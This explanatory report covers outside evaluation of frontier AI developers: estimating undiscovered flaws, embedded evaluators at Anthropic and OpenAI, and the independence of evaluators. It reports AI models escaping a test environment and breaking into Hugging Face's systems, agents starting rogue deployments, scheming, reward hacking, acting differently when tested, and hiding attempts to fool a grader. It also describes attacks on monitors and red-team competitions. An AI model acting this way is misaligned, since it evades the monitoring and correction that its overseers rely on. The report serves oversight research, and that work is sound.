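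estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36

The testers now know of 34 flaws, and the estimate suggests that only two remain. If the system actually has 60, 26 remain. The result looks much more reassuring than before, even though the testers have found fewer flaws.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- The set of flaws stays the same while both testers work.
- A's finding a flaw makes B neither more nor less likely to find it.
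- All flaws are about equally easy to find.
- Somebody can tell reliably whether two reports describe the same flaw.

If the third assumption is false, the estimate can be wrong even when testers never communicate. Suppose a system has 60 flaws, 20 easy to find and 40 hard, and each of two testers has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each tester finds 22 flaws, and about 17 appear on both lists. The estimate is then about 29, less than half the true number, because both lists consist mostly of easy flaws.

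Prizes tend to make testers converge even more on similar attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, testers could earn money for speed and for the number of successful attacks, so it made sense to start with the easiest attacks and reuse any that worked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least five scenarios and against at least two models. In Singapore, the first person to solve a puzzle got the most points. The organisers stopped testers from copying answers by giving each of them different secret texts and banning collaboration, but they had also trained everyone in the same kinds of attack beforehand. At DEF CON, most testers targeted the safety filter, and McGregor and colleagues describe the hackers' experience as fairly similar.

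Prizes can also make the estimate too high. If a bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, others have a reason to avoid known flaws or not report them. The recorded overlap is then too small, which inflates the estimated total. A developer therefore can't assume that its estimate is too low and raise it.

It is harder to tell whether two testers found the same AI weakness than whether the same fish was caught twice. The 62,000 successes in the Gray Swan competition do not represent 62,000 separate weaknesses. If the organisers counted every wording as a different weakness, testers' findings would hardly overlap and the estimate of undiscovered weaknesses would be enormous. If they grouped the successes into a few broad types, every tester would have found nearly all of them and the estimate would be close to zero.

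The estimate also leaves out flaws that no tester had a reason or the ability to look for. Two English-speaking hackers might report nearly the same flaws in a model and know nothing about how it behaves in Khmer. Developers can improve the estimate by choosing testers with different tools, languages and professions, keeping their findings separate until the end, and paying for duplicates. They can also plant some flaws. If the testers find only 12 of 20 planted flaws, they have probably missed many real ones too, even if their lists agree closely.

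## What do evaluators embedded inside AI companies do?

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, usually in its offices and on its computers. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site. Embedded evaluators can examine things the company would be unlikely to send to an outsider, such as records of a model's training and the systems that monitor AI agents at work, and can talk to the staff who run those systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests starting with three jobs: checking whether a company's monitoring covers what its agents do and whether anyone acts on the alarms, testing whether agents can bypass their limits, and looking for deception and similar behaviour at every stage of a model's life.

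In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Even on site, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data from the infrastructure. They also had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

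### Why isn't it enough to test the finished model?

Outside testers usually get brief access to a model, late in its development. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, it had a near-final version for three days and could read the chain of thought on only two of them.

In September 2026, Apollo Research gave examples of problems that tests of the final checkpoint can miss. During internal use before release, a badly behaved model could set itself up on the company's computers without permission or interfere with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company rather than the model. Testing a checkpoint cannot show whether monitors cover every place where agents run, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

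Apollo's other reason is evaluation awareness. A model called Argon misbehaved less than its predecessors in Apollo's tests, but it also mentioned being tested much more often, once greeting the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo therefore had less confidence in the improvement.

Training can also hide a problem. Much of a leading model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training reinforces whatever scored well. Suppose that halfway through, staff notice the model writing about how to fool its grader. They add examples of more acceptable reasoning, and the remarks stop. The model may have stopped trying to fool the grader, or it may only have stopped writing about it. The final checkpoint may look the same either way, but someone with the training records can at least see that there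 was a problem and how the company responded.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes three ways to examine a training run:

- **Test earlier checkpoints.** This needs the least access. The developer could even run the outsider's tests itself and send back the model's answers.
- **Inspect the training data,** including the model's recorded attempts and how the grader scored them. This can show whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour.
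- **Review the company's decisions,** meaning what staff saw go wrong during the run and what they changed in response.

Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A scheming model would escape detection in the final checkpoint only if it avoided obvious misbehaviour whenever people could catch it and its reasoning was too obscure to follow. Inspecting the training run would then help if the reasoning had been readable earlier, but not if it was never readable. Apollo thinks it likely that the reasoning would have been readable earlier, but says it is very uncertain. It also hopes to do these inspections itself, so it has an interest in the answer. But inspections can be worthwhile even if scheming is unlikely, and evaluators can do them during training without delaying the release.

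Secrecy is the harder problem. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much information leaves them. But a training method may fit in a few sentences, and once an evaluator knows it, only a contract can stop them from passing it on.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR also ran a broader pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, mostly without embedding evaluators in the companies involved. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the pilot worked.

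Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR also used its own tests, published material, and findings from the three-week exercise at Anthropic, which a member of Anthropic's staff had started separately. It then wrote a private report for each company and a public report on the whole group. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

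The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after they commented. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

But a company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether only the four named companies took part, or whether a fifth dropped out because it disliked its private report.

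METR acknowledges other compromises. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so the report does little to show which is the most careful.

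METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change within months as the models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to check that they did. He wanted each leading company to give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the idea to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges,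 2026) quotes the pledge but argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to do the job.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitment.

None of this settled what the evaluators would be allowed to do. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published the open letter mentioned earlier, with five minimum conditions:

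1. **Independence.** The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
2. **Several evaluators,** free to say where they disagree, as described earlier.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can talk to the company's board without a filter. The redaction process has a time limit and protects only things like trade secrets, privacy and security.
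4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer can't punish evaluators for unflattering findings by suing them, and their funding is safe if they publish such findings.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon set out its own terms for outside assessors, listing four areas and seven principles and asking for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The Forum's letter doesn't mention such a delay. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

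Embedded evaluators may also have nothing definite to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. An evaluator inside an AI company may first have to work out what to measure, whereas a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum.

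Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers should state their safety claims and evaluators should try to verify or falsify them. This gives both sides specific claims to debate, but it doesn't supply the missing methods.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic was the first company to embed evaluators, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, adds that they can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive material but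 can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but that an outsider who has seen the evidence can publish a conclusion instead. The company also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they evaluate.

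SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but with less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face as well. For now, Anthropic only partly meets the Forum's condition about several evaluators, because it has more than one but only METR has broad access.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins described earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth break-in in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It was in a set of transcripts that the July search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

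At one minute per transcript, six people would need almost 13 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million transcripts. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, much as the company does, and Anthropic's first search shows how easily such a search can miss something. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

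### METR's October review

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that they started under the older access terms, not the new ones, worked only from the company's internal report, and consider their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

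Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims. It says that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also says that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that safeguards would probably limit the damage.

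Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

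METR and Anthropic reached the same answer for rather different reasons, which matters for the next model. If good training and safeguards keep the risk low, it might stay low as models improve. If it is low only because the models aren't capable enough yet, it will probably rise with each new one, and readers can't assume July's conclusion applies to later models. Anthropic's report lists a sudden change in capabilities among its limitations.

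An embedded team could test the monitoring directly instead of relying on a description of it. METR has since published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on much deeper access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They divide the work by subject.

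The six people from Apollo Research will spend their four months investigating subversion, which is when a model undermines the alignment or control of itself or its successors. They will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
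- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo had recommended this claim-based approach, and Cotra's objection applies to it. Evidence of one attempt would refute the third claim, but finding none in four months would support it only to the extent that Apollo searched well. The first claim is even vaguer, since an incentive might be spread thinly across hundreds of training tasks.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes). Goodfire will analyse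 models' internals to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Models' internals | Checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from one run | A few models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts |
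| **Scope** | Risk assessments across the company's models and practices | Subversion, and whether anyone would detect it | Monitoring and debugging training | Misbehaviour in the largest training run | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| **Pay** | Evaluators shouldn't hold equity; any fee is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
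| **Redaction** | Narrow categories of sensitive material | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Right to publish** | Yes, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | Yes, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Yes, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Yes, except results on internal-only models |

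Apollo faces unusual limits on its conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells a member of Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the engineer isn't on a list of approved contacts, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

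These rules stop an assessor from publishing office gossip as fact. But a worried employee who isn't on the list, and who may be the person most worth hearing from, can't discuss a problem with Apollo in any depth without the company finding out.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is also awkward, because the risks of internal use were a large part of the argument for embedding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. The board might therefore learn about a serious problem in an unreleased model without the public hearing about it.

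In return, both Apollo and Transluce can publicly describe the limits of their work. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is useful because the public will at least know when a company turns down a reasonable request.

### Is this employee-like access?

Several safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Ordinary employees learn a great deal about what is going wrong by talking to colleagues and reading Slack.

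Mowshowitz also thinks the terms fall short, but he is pleased that the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work without being forced to. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

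OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says these include some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

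The critics are right about the pledge. The best evidence comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which says that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access. OpenAI's argument about needs is more reasonable as a defence of a first phase than as a reading of what Altman promised. Another weakness is that OpenAI decides what each evaluation needs, and an assessor can't easily ask for a document without knowing that it exists.

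Limited access may still be enough to answer a narrow question. METR doesn't need access to Slack to search a training run for misbehaviour, and a thorough study of OpenAI's largest run could teach outsiders more than a brief review of the whole company. Limited access is a bigger problem for broader claims. To judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would want to know about every place where OpenAI uses them, including any that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

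The arrangements are also temporary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a senior employee formally responsible for the company's response. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI falls well short of that, although the two organizations intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

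## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it in other ways, though worries about independence usually start with money. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access suggests that even an evaluator with a detailed contract can need the company's goodwill.

### How independence fails

A company that hires its own assessor can hire a different one next time. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which similar incentives tilted findings towards what management wanted, and notes that this can happen without fraud. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, but nobody seems to have measured whether payment changes what AI evaluators report.

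Refusing payment also has drawbacks for evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, using larger, established industries as its model. METR relies mainly on donations, and its founder said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limits its hiring because AI companies pay their staff so much.

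Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a developer for access, and a developer that controls most of the evidence can influence the evaluator. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment, relying largely on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR then approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed these arrangements, and there is no sign that an edit changed a conclusion.

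Other business with the developer can matter more than the fee for an assessment. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions consulting for the company. Koivula and Tlaie say that it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In AI, Accenture evaluates Anthropic, and in December 2025 the two companies also announced a partnership to bring Claude to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too big to need Anthropic's money, but a damning report could hurt a product that its own consultants recommend.

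People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Someone like that knows where to look for problems, but may have to judge former colleagues' work. Koivula and Tlaie write that people who leave AI companies may own shares they can't sell for some time. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later also has a reason to soften criticism of it.

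Social ties are common because the field is small. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That rules out the most direct conflict, but it doesn't establish when he and OpenAI began discussing the seat.

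Evaluators can declare a marriage or a salary more easily than beliefs they share with a developer. Those who think losing control of AI is the main danger will test for that first, and may find it easier to trust a developer whose leaders say the same. The overlaps Bak-Coleman found among the AI Evaluator Forum's members come closest to a documented case.

An evaluator may also fear retaliation, such as a lawsuit or the loss of future work. The closest public case involves three OpenAI employees rather than an evaluator, and OpenAI denies retaliating.

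### AEF-1 and how SecureBio applies it

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals with several of these problems. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes five parts and how it applies each one:

1. **Sufficient access and resources.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one due for release, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses what it received. If that wasn't enough, it says so in its public report.
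2. **Few conflicts of interest.** It charges some companies for the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. Payment never depends on the results, and no developer may control its work. Each public report states whether SecureBio received funding, along with any other relevant conflict.
3. **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.
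4. **Transparent methods and results.** It publishes which tests it ran, with which scaffolds, tools and settings, what the results were, and how long it had access. It also plans to say which of its tests are private, shared or public.
5. **Protection of sensitive information.** It withholds protected intellectual property and material that could help someone misuse biology. A developer can't remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

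Applied this way, the standard relies heavily on disclosure. An evaluator could ask for a model without safeguards, get a refusal, report the refusal and still comply with the standard. The developer can also choose the evaluator and pay for the work. Relying on disclosure is a reasonable start for a young field, because readers who know about a conflict of interest can allow for it, although they have to guess how much.

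SecureBio's promise of autonomy covers its own public reports, but it wouldn't stop a developer from editing a summary in the developer's system card, as Anthropic was able to do with METR's. SecureBio partly addresses this by going beyond AEF-1 and publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

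A standard like this is also more convincing if an outsider checks compliance. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says that people will always doubt an assessor's impartiality "when it's a pay-for-play business". He wants accreditors to sit above the assessors and make sure everyone follows the same rules. SecureBio describes no outside check on its own compliance.

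### Can METR check Anthropic?

METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges, whose September essay opposed Amodei's plan to embed METR at Anthropic, thinks METR would probably have to step aside under a similar rule. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Gyges wants it to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would let outsiders check whether METR follows this policy.

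METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens are these companies' main product. The $600,000 theft described earlier gives some idea of what tokens are worth.

The rest of the argument about money is less direct. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from, and METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is impossible to prove.

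METR was once open to limited donations from AI companies' employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if those donations made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts none from employees of leading developers, but that rule doesn't obviously cover a foundation whose money comes from a developer's investors.

Gyges also says that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to oversee a company of thousands, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's employees evaluate models. That doubt looks exaggerated, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff. The point about size is fair, because METR can investigate selected questions but can't watch the whole company.

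Anthropic can also end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel a government examiner. Gyges is right that this makes Amodei's comparison with bank supervision misleading. METR once described its role more modestly, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said that it hadn't meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude.

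A weak check can still be useful. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and its October review criticised the company's risk report. METR's ties to Anthropic would have made it more lenient, so they give little reason to doubt those criticisms and more reason to be cautious about its agreement that the risk was low.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and that critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people from leading developers are well suited to the work. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field, but they can still do harm.

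The proposed alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI for clients, but it would need to show that it had no other important business with the developer. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Few companies would want to show a competitor how they train their models.

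### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes their very different accounts of what happened:

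- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.
- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

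OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI hasn't published specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if the rule is unclear.

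The former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI signed METR as an embedded assessor in November, so the first fear didn't come true. But Korbak describes a security guard walking METR's contact out of the building, and colleagues who saw this may now tell evaluators less. The Forum's condition on retaliation protects evaluators, but the employees who talk to them need protection too. A written list of what employees may share would help both sides.

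### What happened when pollution auditors changed employers

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

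The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

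The experiment introduced its main changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. Still, it is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work.

AI developers could copy the central pool fairly easily. Random assignment is harder because it needs several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke, but only a few teams can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

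Back-checks work for some AI evaluations, because a second team can rerun a benchmark or mark the same transcripts again. Suppose an evaluator produces 30 reports a year, three of them falsely reassuring, and a checker repeats six chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false report is about 50%. An evaluator of leading models may write only a handful of important reports a year, so checking part of every report would make more sense.

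A technician can measure a chimney again, but a judgement that a company is unlikely to lose control of its models is much harder to back-check because this risk has no agreed measure. Cotra objected to talk of verifying it for that reason. Bonuses for accuracy would be risky here, because evaluators who were paid more for agreeing with a second team might learn to give whatever answer they expected that team to give.

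The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could penalize them, whereas an AI developer that gets a bad report under a voluntary arrangement can publish a response and change nothing.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled fund** | Developers no longer pay their own evaluators | Developers still control access, and may influence the fund |
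| **Assignment by a third body** | Developers can't shop for a friendly evaluator | There may be only one qualified candidate |
| **Licensing and oversight** | Someone checks evaluators' conflicts and competence | Nobody can certify a method that doesn't exist yet |
| **Rotation** | Long, comfortable relationships | Each new team has to learn the company's systems |
| **Several evaluators at once** | One team's mistakes or loyalties | Biases that all the teams share |

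Koivula and Tlaie combine the first two remedies. They propose that each leading developer pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10–50 million by their estimate, into a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million would buy at least 16 audits at the lowest level of assurance, so the fund might run out of qualified people before it runs out of money.

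An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. The Forum is the developers' own association, so much of the fund's independence would depend on who appoints the nonprofit's board. The plan also includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

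Brundage and colleagues put more weight on supervising the evaluators. They propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The nonprofit would be modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. They also want evaluators to disclose financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between industry and auditing. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they are proposing rules for their own employers. Established evaluators might also help write rules that newcomers can't afford to meet.

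Accreditation would help customers now. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would set it up first because clients can't tell who is able to do the work. An accreditor could already check an evaluator's security, finances and accuracy in marking transcripts. Waiting periods before evaluators can assess a former employer have a greater drawback. METR recruits people who might otherwise work for AI developers, and a two-year wait would leave METR with fewer people to assess a company who understand its systems.

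Rotating evaluators has a similar drawback, although Koivula and Tlaie note that listed companies in the UK already have to change auditors. If only two teams can run a certain test, each will return after one term away.

Using several evaluators is the easiest remedy to start with, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun doing so. It works best when the teams have little in common. If only one team has the specialist skills, a fund could pay people from outside AI safety to check the parts of the evaluation that don't require those skills. For example, a statistician could check whether the results support the conclusion, and an accountant could review the evaluator's list of conflicts of interest.

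## What can the public learn from partly redacted reports?

Even when an evaluator is independent, readers see only the evidence it is free to publish. For its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

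### What METR found at Anthropic

If AI speeds up a company's research, stronger models may arrive before anyone has worked out how to test them. To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a few METR staff, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They didn't try the unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR didn't ask to, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

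Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

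The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

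Even a few disclosed numbers can be valuable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with Mythos, and then went back to its old pace. That argument is much harder to make now that METR has published scores for unreleased models.

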